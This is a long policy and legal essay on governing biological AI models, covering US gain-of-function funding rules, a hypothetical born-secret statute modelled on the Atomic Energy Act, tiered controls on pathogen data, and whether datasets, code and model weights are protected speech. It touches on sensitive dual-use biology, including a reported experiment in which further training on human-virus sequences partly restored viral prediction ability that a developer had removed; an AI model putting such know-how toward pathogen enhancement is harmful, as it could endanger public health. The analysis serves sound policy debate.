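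Biological AI raises the same problem of timing. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, calls for developers to test for the most dangerous capabilities before release, so that they can add safeguards or limit access. The paper warns that attempts to restrict scientific information face "acute practical and legal challenges", especially in biology, so it proposes focusing on the few capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

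### Conditions on federal money

The United States now controls dangerous biological research mainly by choosing which research to fund. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. On 20 July 2026 the administration followed it with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced a 2024 policy and several older ones.

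The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work with a biological agent that aims at, or substantially risks, one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or weakening people's immunity to it, if the result could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson believes the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now). Agencies may still fund a project that might produce one of these outcomes, but an independent panel must first review it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

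Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either group, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly falls into either group must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates these rules can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false statements could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who defraud it.

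The policy puts much less pressure on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers, and it directs institutions with federal funding to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. It also allows purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. The policy does apply if a scientist plans to make such a design in a laboratory. The 2024 policy had recommended oversight of computational models that could help design dangerous agents, according to Pannu and colleagues. The new policy instead creates a government group to monitor AI in biology, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with a funding ban.

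The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, also requires grant recipients to follow its laboratory biosafety guidelines. A proposed replacement, open for comment until 19 October, would cover more kinds of hazardous laboratory work but still apply only to institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

The executive order remains in force at the end of 2026 while agencies put the new policy into effect. Its suspension of funding lasts until they issue detailed guidance and set up the review system. One passage of the policy gives agencies until 17 November to issue guidance, while another gives them until mid-January 2027. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese science magazine's report, states that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.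 The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the magazine that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

The society now called ASM, which began screening its own journals in 2002, also argues that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A born-secret law for biology would need a definition too, and mistakes in it would harm researchers more, because publishing under a vague secrecy law could send them to prison, while those who lose a federal grant under a vague rule can look for other money.

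Funding conditions leave large gaps. A company or laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, although ignoring it may hurt a later application for funds. Universities with federal life sciences funding must check all their biological research and report any risky projects that other donors pay for, but the policy does not forbid those projects. Even the reporting duty probably does not apply if a professor at such a university trains a model with a private foundation's money, because the definitions concern work with a biological agent. The policy does not cover foreign scientists who receive no American money. Separate regulations on possessing certain pathogens apply regardless of who pays for the research, but they do not restrict what people write about those pathogens.

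The U.S. Government acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, where it writes that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research at all American institutions. On 17 November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described new legislation as something for officials to explore. A statute could close the domestic gap by banning the experiments, regardless of who funds them, without making any information secret. The ban would not cover a model that its developer trains and releases without doing any laboratory work.

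## What a biological version would have to define

A statute covering such a model would have to define what it made secret. Congress faced the same task with atomic energy in the winter of 1945–46, and its first attempt failed.

### The line Congress tried to draw in 1946

War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill after the war. Scientists who had worked on the bomb led much of the opposition to it, partly because they thought its secrecy rules were too strict, and the bill never passed. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 was milder, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. It would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Basic information included theoretical knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. It also included "all results capable of accomplishment", but not the techniques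 for accomplishing them, so roughly, a scientist could have disclosed that something was possible but not how to do it.

Congress dropped the distinction between basic knowledge and practical know-how because it could not separate the two, and it controlled both. W. H. Davis told a Senate committee hearing in January 1946 that in his experience they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, dates the change of approach to April, when the committee added a "draconian" secrecy provision.

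The line between results and techniques would work even less well in biology, where the result often contains the technique. A laboratory can't usefully report that a particular genetic change makes a virus spread more easily without naming the change. A reader would still need skill and equipment to make the virus, but the laboratory could not publish a harmless result and keep the technique secret.

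Restricting information by subject is more promising for biology than it was for atomic energy, because most of biology has nothing to do with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A statute could cover only certain virus families and certain properties, such as transmissibility.

The drafters of a biological definition would lack an advantage that Congress had in defining nuclear information. The nuclear definition refers to things that people make, atomic weapons and special nuclear material, and almost nobody outside a government programme needed to know how to make a weapon. Pathogens, however, occur in nature, and doctors and vaccine makers have to study the same properties that would interest an attacker.

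### An illustrative clause and five tests

Suppose a drafter copied the structure of the nuclear definition. The wording here is purely illustrative and comes from no bill:

> "Restricted biological data" means all data concerning (1) the design or production of pathogens capable of causing a human pandemic; (2) genetic changes that make such pathogens spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity; or (3) the use of computer models to predict or design such changes, except data that the responsible Secretary has declassified.

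Part (1) would probably cover the genome of a dangerous influenza virus that scientists published twenty years ago, because a genome is the starting point for producing a virus. The exception would not apply, since no Secretary has declassified the genome. Every public database with a copy would then contain secret information on the day the law took effect. Congress did not have this problem in 1946, when most of what it wanted to protect was already secret.

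An exemption for published data would remove the absurdity of restricting what is already public, but the statute would still have to state whether assembling a training set from that data creates new restricted data. Developers build training sets by collecting public sequences, cleaning them and adding labels. The government argued in the *Progressive* case that a dangerous combination of public facts could itself be secret, and a training set is a combination of this sort. If assembling one does create restricted data, much ordinary work in computational biology would need an official's permission. Otherwise, the exemption would cover a large part of what a developer needs.

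The clause is meant to cover new measurements linking genetic changes to transmissibility, and it does. It also covers a measurement showing that a change does not affect transmissibility, because "all data concerning" has no threshold of danger. A public health laboratory that tested whether a new strain could spread between people would produce restricted data, and it could not send the results to a foreign vaccine maker without clearance.

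The laboratory might not know that the clause applied. Whether a virus is "capable of causing a human pandemic" can be unclear for months, but a born-secret rule takes effect at creation, whatever anyone knew at the time. If the strain later spread around the world, every e-mail sharing the early results would turn out to have contained restricted data. A requirement that the sender had "reason to believe" the information would be used to cause harm, like the one in the nuclear Act, would protect most scientists from prison, but they still would not know beforehand what they could send.

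A model trained without viral data should fall outside the law. There is some evidence that leaving these data out makes a model less capable with viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training. It also reports that Evo 2, whose training data had a similar gap, was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

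These results come from particular tests and do not prove that either model is harmless, but they suggest that Evo 2's weights contain little about the subjects in part (2). Part (3) is more troublesome because a judge could read "all data concerning" the use of computer models to include the weights of any model that somebody might use for the purpose. The clause would then cover nearly every model of DNA.

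The difficulty grows when someone other than the developer downloads the same model and trains it further. Researchers who also worked on the Bloomfield paper did this with Evo 2, using sequences from viruses that infect humans. The altered model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The original model was weak in this area, and better prediction does not amount to the ability to design a dangerous virus. But the experiment shows that others can partly undo a developer's decision to exclude data.

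The clause probably restricts the altered file, but it does not restrict the original. The person who altered the file breaks no law until she shares it, and she can do the work on rented computers without any official knowing. A definition based on what a file contains today therefore misses the risk. Congress could extend the clause to any model that further training would make dangerous, but that might again include most open models of DNA, which would be far too broad.

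The final case is a general chatbot that can operate a biological model. The chatbot may contain no secret information about viruses, and the biological model may be lawful by itself. A user asks in plain English for a certain kind of design, and the chatbot chooses the settings, runs the model and sorts the results. If the design is dangerous, this process creates restricted data on the user's computer, although neither program contained any. Part (3) might cover the chatbot's information about how to run the model, but it would then also cover the model's user manual, which contains the same kind of information.

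For now, some specialists worry less about chatbots alone than about chatbots combined with biological models. Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's authors, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that her concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, write that scientists are making rapid progress in joining biological models to general-purpose reasoning models and AI agents. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also sees biological models and language models converging. A statute that regulated each program separately could soon be out of date.

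### Data, weights or outputs

"Data" in the clause could mean a table of measurements, a model's weights or a design the model produces. Zhang and Henderson have considered weights and outputs in the nuclear case, where the Atomic Energy Act already applies.

They think a chatbot that prints instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. Based on the *Progressive* case, they see a high chance of liability even if the chatbot assembled the instructions from public sources. An open model might be born secret as soon as training encodes nuclear information in its weights, provided the public can retrieve that information. Perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. If the weights are closed and a filter works, the law might apply only to the outputs.

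It would be hard to treat only some of the weights in a model file as secret, because training usually spreads what a model learns across a great many weights. An official could not black out the secret ones as she might black out a paragraph, so in practice either the whole file or none of it would probably be secret.

The distinction between open and closed weights also fits the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data better than it fits the Act's definition of Restricted Data. A company that keeps its model's weights closed and filters the answers does not communicate the restricted information. But on the strict reading of the definition, information is Restricted Data wherever it is stored, so the status of the weights could not depend on whether they are on a private server or a public website.

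The analysis applies only partly to biology. Nuclear secrets exist before the model does, so officials can compare a chatbot's answer with their classification guides. A biological design model can produce a sequence that nobody has seen, so there is no existing secret to compare it with. The model's weights hold general patterns learned from many sequences, and the model uses these to generate a design when a user runs it, rather than retrieving a stored one.

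A design's legal status might then depend on whether it works, which nobody would know. If a model produced a batch of designs for a human pathogen and only a small share would work, as with Evo 2's bacteriophages, no one could pick out the dangerous ones by reading the file. A law that covered only the working designs would leave the user unable to tell which ones were secret, while a law that covered the whole batch would make even useless sequences secret because of what the user had asked for.

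If a model's weights are closed, a government could still regulate the company that hosts it, because the company can refuse requests. But filtering biological information would be harder than filtering nuclear information. A nuclear filter can check for particular facts, while a biological filter would have to estimate what a new sequence does in a living body, which is often the problem scientists built the model to solve.

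Zhang and Henderson come closest to the biological case when they discuss autonomous research systems that might reconstruct a nuclear secret. They leave open when such a reconstruction becomes "born classified." They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models to work out secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene later. In biology, that could mean controlling the laboratory work needed to turn a design into a virus.

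Data are the easiest of the three possible targets to define. They exist before any model is trained on them, and a person can see from a dataset's label which virus and which property it concerns. Weights are harder to define because people can't interpret them without tests, and outputs are harder because a model can produce endless variations. But a law aimed at data would affect a dangerous model only indirectly.

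### Secrecy at creation or once a capability is shown

Congress would also have to choose when secrecy begins. If it begins when a model is created, the rule covers even developers the government has never heard of, but they must decide for themselves whether their models meet the definition, and the illustrative clause is little help. Secrecy could instead begin when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, much as research on isotope separation can stay open until it shows "reasonable potential".

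A capability rule would treat several of the five objects more sensibly. The published genome and the model trained without viral data would stay unrestricted, and the altered model would be restricted only if it crossed a threshold. The chatbot and the biological model could be tested as a single system, so the law would no longer depend on which program contained the secret.

A biological threshold would be harder to set than the nuclear one. The Atomic Energy Commission's rule referred to "practical quantities" of material, which an isotope laboratory can weigh. Pannu, Bloomfield and others have proposed a list of biological capabilities of concern, including the ability to predict or generate more transmissible variants of pandemic pathogens. Full proof that a model could generate such a variant might require making and testing it, a kind of dangerous experiment that the federal government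 no longer funds. Regulators would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model predicts the properties of variants that scientists have already measured.

This rule would also give developers a reason not to test their models, since a test result could make a laboratory's main product secret. Congress could require testing before release, but that would amount to a licensing system in which models that failed the test became secret. The requirement would cover every developer of a biological model of a certain type or above a certain size, including the many whose work poses no danger.

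An official body could instead decide which models need attention. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing office, to define the "narrow subset" of biological models that pose risks to society. The aim would be to assess those models and reduce their risks, not necessarily to make them secret. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a related proposal that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote for NTI in January 2026. Their proposal would restrict access to biological AI tools more tightly as the risk level rises. Both proposals resemble ordinary classification more than the born-secret rule, because somebody has to judge a particular model or type of model.

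Congress could not leave all the details to such a body. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Department of Energy has spent decades narrowing a broad nuclear definition through regulations. A new agency that interpreted a vague biological clause in the same way would be more open to legal challenge, so Congress would have to state plainly whether the agency could restrict data, block the release of model weights, or both.

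The statute should also settle what states may do. Zhang and Henderson point to SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have made AI developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear, biological and other weapons. They find nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that preserves state laws on nuclear information, so the Act may already override them. A biological statute copied from it could likewise override a state's requirement to test a model, even if the federal definition did not cover that model.

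### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal avoids many of these difficulties by controlling data before developers can train on them. Their argument depends on the data being scarce. Computing power and programming skill are widely available, but good data on how pathogens behave are expensive to produce and require expertise. That scarcity makes such data the closest equivalent in biological AI to special nuclear material. The comparison is limited, however, because anyone who obtains a dataset can copy it at almost no cost.

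The Biosecurity Data Levels run from zero to four. They are unrelated to the biosafety levels for laboratories, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data covered | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed in a higher level | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
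| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants from families that could cause human pandemics, with spread, severity or immune evasion enhanced beyond known natural strains | Screening before access |

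The vast majority of biological data would stay at level zero. At levels three and four, scientists would work in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems already used for medical records. A researcher sends her code to the system instead of downloading the data, and the operators check the results before they leave the system. She could train a model there but could not take away the raw weights if the training data were highly hazardous.

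This last rule is a clever answer to the problem of unreadable weights. A model's status follows from its training data, so nobody has to inspect the file or prove what the model can do. The rule can still be too strict, since a model may learn nothing dangerous from dangerous data. It also depends on preventing leaks. A developer with a leaked copy of the data can train the same model elsewhere, and proving where its abilities came from would be difficult.

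Despite its mild tone, the scheme resembles a born-secret law in that it would apply to all scientists, including those without government funding, and a project leader would classify her data before collecting them. But approved researchers could use the data, and scientists would be guaranteed an answer within a set time and could appeal official decisions to an independent body. The authors contrast this with the National Institutes of Health, where committees on access to human genetic data can take months to decide and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

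Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules and revisit them regularly. Local or regional committees would review project leaders' classifications, and the Board would handle the more worrying experiments. In 1946, by contrast, Congress fixed the definition itself. A board can correct mistakes as the science changes, but it can also expand its own authority, so the limits Congress set and the appeals process would matter a great deal.

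Bloomfield and colleagues apply the governance scheme only to new data. This leaves long-published genomes unrestricted and avoids a futile attempt to recall files from the internet. But anyone can still train an open model on the many viral sequences already public. In the Evo 2 experiment, training on sequence data alone improved the model's predictions about human viruses.

The authors argue that the most dangerous abilities probably require more than genome sequences. They assume that a genome by itself reveals little about how a virus spreads or causes disease, because cells and bodies are so complicated, and that models need measurements of those effects. If so, much of the important data does not exist yet, and controls could still be introduced in time. But the authors acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that the framework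 would need revision if models can generalise from such data. The case for the scheme depends more on this question than on any other, and experiments that add or remove particular types of data could settle it.

The tiers are also vaguer than the final rules are meant to be. Each one covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, a phrase the paper itself criticises in older research policies for requiring non-experts to make uncertain guesses. Under the paper's proposal, the Board would replace it with objective rules on virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it did, the scheme would be vague, like the illustrative clause, and vagueness can make a law unconstitutional.

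Its scope is also uneven. Level one could include any new genome of a virus that infects a plant or animal, which would bring crop scientists into a system meant for pandemics. Bacteria do not appear above level zero. Yassif supports tiered access to data but leaves open how broad the controls need to be, including whether controlling data linked to human pathogens would be enough. A narrow scheme might not stop a malicious user, but a broad one would lose the main advantage over a born-secret law.

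According to the paper, researchers who had gathered for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA endorsed the general idea of data controls. Axios puts their number at more than 100 but reports that they endorsed the framework, which seems to overstate their support. The five levels are the authors' own attempt to put the general idea into practice, and they call their examples preliminary.

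They do claim that controlling the data needed to make a model dangerous would help openness in one way, by giving developers less reason to worry about releasing their models. Pannu told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers exclude viral data on their own judgement.

An outbreak would be the hardest test. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to decide which outbreaks are significant. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the framework, applies it to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and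 BioNTech were using such findings to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The framework's levels three and four might have restricted much of that research while a panel considered an exemption, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

The Board could avoid the delay by leaving data on any newly detected human virus open unless it objected. But scientists often measure transmissibility and immune evasion most intensively in the first months of an outbreak, so this rule would release many of the measurements that the top levels are meant to restrict. The Board could restrict new data again once the outbreak ended, but it could not recover data already on the internet.

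## Whether biological data, code and model weights are protected speech

The First Amendment limits a law against sharing biological datasets or model weights only if sharing them counts as speech. Even then, a court could uphold the law if the government's reasons were strong enough to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints that Judge Warren considered in *The Progressive* case. If sharing them isn't speech, that presumption wouldn't apply, and Congress could regulate the release of a model much as it regulates the sale of a dangerous chemical.

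The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or chatbot output is speech (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The main rulings come from the federal courts of appeals. Each regional court covers a group of states called a circuit, and its decisions bind only the federal courts there, so a university in Ohio can have stronger protection than one in New Jersey.

### Papers and sequence data

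A scientific paper has the strongest claim to protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a an on posting code that unlocks copyrighted works, but it also wrote that even "dry information" with no political or artistic point has received protection. It quoted an earlier ruling that scientific debate has the same protection as political debate, and it listed *The Progressive* case as an example of a court applying the First Amendment to technical information.

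Courts have given less protection to some kinds of instructions. One appeals court refused in 1972 to protect instructions for building an explosive device, and others have refused to protect advice on breaking the tax laws. In 1987, however, a court protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act. A prosecutor could compare a paper on making a virus more transmissible to the explosives instructions. The comparison is weak if the paper reports an experiment to other scientists, but stronger if it is a step-by-step protocol with no other evident purpose.

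Whether the First Amendment protects biological sequence data is a closer question, and none of these rulings dealt with it. Suppose a file lists the genomes of several hundred virus variants, with a measurement of how well each infects human cells. The file states facts, and in 1976 the Supreme Court treated a plain list of facts, prescription drug prices, as speech. It doesn't matter that few people can read a genome. The Second Circuit noted that the First Amendment covers other notations that outsiders can't read, and wrote that how easily people understand a work is "irrelevant to the constitutional inquiry".

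The government could reply that a genome is also a set of instructions, because a machine can turn the letters into DNA. The Second Circuit distinguished blueprints and recipes, which achieve nothing until a person understands them and acts on them, from computer code, which can produce its result at the click of a mouse. A viral genome is closer to a blueprint, since somebody has to order the DNA and skilled people then have to grow a virus from it. The measurements have an even stronger claim to protection, because a machine can't build anything from them. The government's better argument may be that nobody reads a training set of trillions of letters, and that its only use is as input to a computer.

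If the measurements are speech, the Biosecurity Data Levels have a constitutional problem, because they would restrict what scientists may do with their own results. The measurements at the highest levels also look much like the contents of an ordinary scientific paper.

### Source code

Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Python. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and under the Commerce Department's rules, posting it online usually counted as exporting it.

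Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and two short programs, and later translated the programs into English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it dropped its claim to the paper after he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can directly control a computer. She answered that accepting this argument would let "one drop of 'direct functionality'" overwhelm the protection the expression would otherwise have.

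Her ruling was narrow. She found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards, and she added that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was mainly a tool that most people want only for hiding their messages. Bernstein also had an advantage that the developers of a working model would lack, because he had left out a necessary part of Snuffle. The code he submitted could not encrypt anything and was plainly meant to make a point.

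The decision is not a precedent, although advocates of open software often cite it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999, when it voted to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case. Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, is in California, and the federal courts there are not bound by the best-known ruling that would favour it.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has lasted better. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled software. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They thought a court should consider what the code does only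 when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and they accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. The government had just amended the export rules, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

*Corley* shows how much the second stage can matter. The case concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech when it conveys information a person can understand, but it also considered what DeCSS did. It adopted the trial judge's reasoning that anyone who received the program could copy it perfectly and send it on, so the only rational assumption was that people would use it once it was public. Congress could therefore restrict the program because of what it did, under a more lenient standard than judges apply to a law aimed at ideas.

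The reasoning about copies applies well to open models, but the reasoning about use applies less well. DeCSS unlocked a film as soon as someone ran it, whereas a design for a virus harms nobody until someone makes the virus.

The newest appeals ruling makes it harder for developers to claim that their code is protected speech. A 2018 New Jersey law made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its complaint in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In the opinion, quoted by the gun-rights website Bearing Arms (2026), the court accepts that some code is speech but excludes "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". A person who claims protection must therefore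 set out facts showing that people use the code to communicate ideas, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is automatically protected speech or qualifies only with further evidence, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

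The code released with a biological model would probably pass even the Third Circuit's test. Other scientists read training code to check how a team processed its data and to find mistakes, and they often adapt it for their own experiments.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, but probably does not protect the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and they serve as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, from weights, which work mainly as machine-readable instructions.

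The difference in scale supports them. Snuffle's entire source code filled fewer than four printed pages, while the weights of the largest Evo 2 model would fill 40 million pages at a thousand numbers per page.

Mark and Scher's legal support is weaker than they suggest. They compare weights to object code and state that the Ninth Circuit refused to treat object code as speech. But the panel expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. The Second Circuit came closer to treating object code as speech, finding undisputed evidence that experienced programmers can read it. That finding only slightly strengthens the case for protecting weights, because object code is a translation of something a person wrote, and no person wrote Evo 2's weights.

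The argument for protecting model weights is that they carry knowledge, even if nobody can read it directly. A biologist can recover some of the patterns Evo 2 learned by using it to score mutations. Nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record by eye either, yet banning the sale of a particular record would plainly restrict speech. However, a record reproduces a performance that somebody intended others to hear, while the patterns in Evo 2 are regularities of nature that its developers may not know it learned.

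In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that the people who develop AI make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies choose which posts to show. His subject is AI outputs, but the argument can extend to the weights, which result from those choices. In Evo 2, the clearest such choice was to exclude viruses that infect plants, animals and people. A safety measure could thus become evidence that the model is protected expression. The government would answer that the team left the viruses out to limit what the model could do, not to communicate a message.

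Other supporters of openness accept that the law is unsettled. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to look for test cases on creating, distributing and using advanced AI, and to go beyond the slogan that code is speech. He thinks it should matter a good deal that the technology is a large *language* model. That argument does not apply to a model of DNA, because it learns from sequences that no human wrote.

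Under current rulings, the case against protecting weights is somewhat stronger. The Second Circuit asked whether instructions convey information that a person can understand, and nobody can yet read weights that way. But under the Third Circuit's test, whether weights are protected could depend on the evidence. A university could show that biologists examine a model's weights to learn which features of a genome the model detects, and that they share altered versions of the weights as research results. The government could show that most people who download the weights only want to run the model.

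### Outputs

The closest ruling on model outputs comes from a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center. She said the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

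Scholars disagree mainly about whether speech needs a speaker. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Barthold replies that Americans are entitled to encounter ideas regardless of their source. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda, and treat a chatbot as a tool its user speaks through. Salib thinks that outputs are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government regulates listening or the tools people use to speak.

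A biological model's predictions may have a stronger claim to protection than its designs. If a model classifies a mutation as a probable cause of disease, a doctor reads the result and decides what to do, so she has a fair claim to be receiving information. If it produces a DNA sequence that goes straight to a synthesis machine, the output resembles that of the program in *Vartuli*, an earlier Second Circuit case. That program issued instructions to buy and sell currency futures, and its makers told users to obey them without second-guessing. The court held that the program, used as its makers intended, was not producing protected speech, even though its signals were in words. The same DNA sequence could be protected if a scientist later published it in a paper, because she would then be the speaker.

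### A university publishes everything at once

Suppose a university group measures how genetic changes affect the spread of an influenza virus and trains a model on the results. It posts a paper, the data, the training code and the weights on the same day, much as the Evo 2 team did. A court would almost certainly treat the paper as speech, and probably the table of measurements too. A court in Ohio would also treat the code as speech, as would one in New Jersey if the group explained how other scientists use the code. Courts could rule either way on whether the weights are speech.

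The illustrative clause on "restricted biological data" covers "all data concerning" the genetic changes, so it would make all four files secret despite these differences. This breadth gives a born-secret law its reach, but it also means that the government could not defend the law simply by proving that weights are not speech, because it would also have to justify keeping the paper secret.

A law limited to weights would avoid the strongest objections but leave a model's developers free to publish everything another laboratory needs to retrain it. Retraining would take many chips for a model the size of Evo 2, but only a few for one the size of RoseTTAFold.

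Another legal risk of defining papers, data, code and weights together is that a court that rejects the rules on one may strike down the rest. In *Bernstein*, the government asked the court to strike down only the rules on source code and keep the rest, including those on object code. The panel refused because the regulations defined their terms together, and separating them would have meant rewriting individual sentences. The opinion was withdrawn and is not binding, and courts usually try to save the valid parts of a statute if those parts can operate without the rest. But Congress would make this easier by writing separate provisions for each category.

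## Whether a ban on release could survive in court

Suppose a university group is about to post an influenza model with its paper, measurements and code, and a court has accepted that at least some of this material is speech. The government can still ask a judge to stop the release, but it has to justify the order. The hardest test it could face is Justice Stewart's from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Judge Warren loosened that test in *The Progressive* case of 1979.

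### The harm test applied to biology

The government would find it easiest to show that the damage would be "irreparable", because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it or bring back people who die in a pandemic. But a judge would want to know what could stop a release from leading to a pandemic. If vaccines, treatments or checks on DNA orders could prevent an outbreak, even an irreversible release might never cause that damage.

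"Direct" is harder to show, because after the upload someone would still have to download the model, want to do harm, get a design from it, obtain the DNA, grow a virus and spread it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone must make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical effect, and that the design may not be viable.

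The chain of events was also long in 1979, since a foreign government would still have had to build the bomb. Warren dealt with this by treating other countries' faster progress as the damage. A government lawyer could likewise argue that a biological model does its damage by shortening a hostile programme. Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence. They note that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, while nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Biology falls between the two, because we know from history what a pandemic can do, but nobody has shown that releasing a particular model would make one more likely.

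Whether the harm would be "immediate" depends on who uses the model. A state laboratory could act fastest, but it already employs experts who could do much of the work without help. A novice has more to gain but must first learn to work in a laboratory, and could take months to learn or fail. A trained biologist working outside her specialty may gain the most. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

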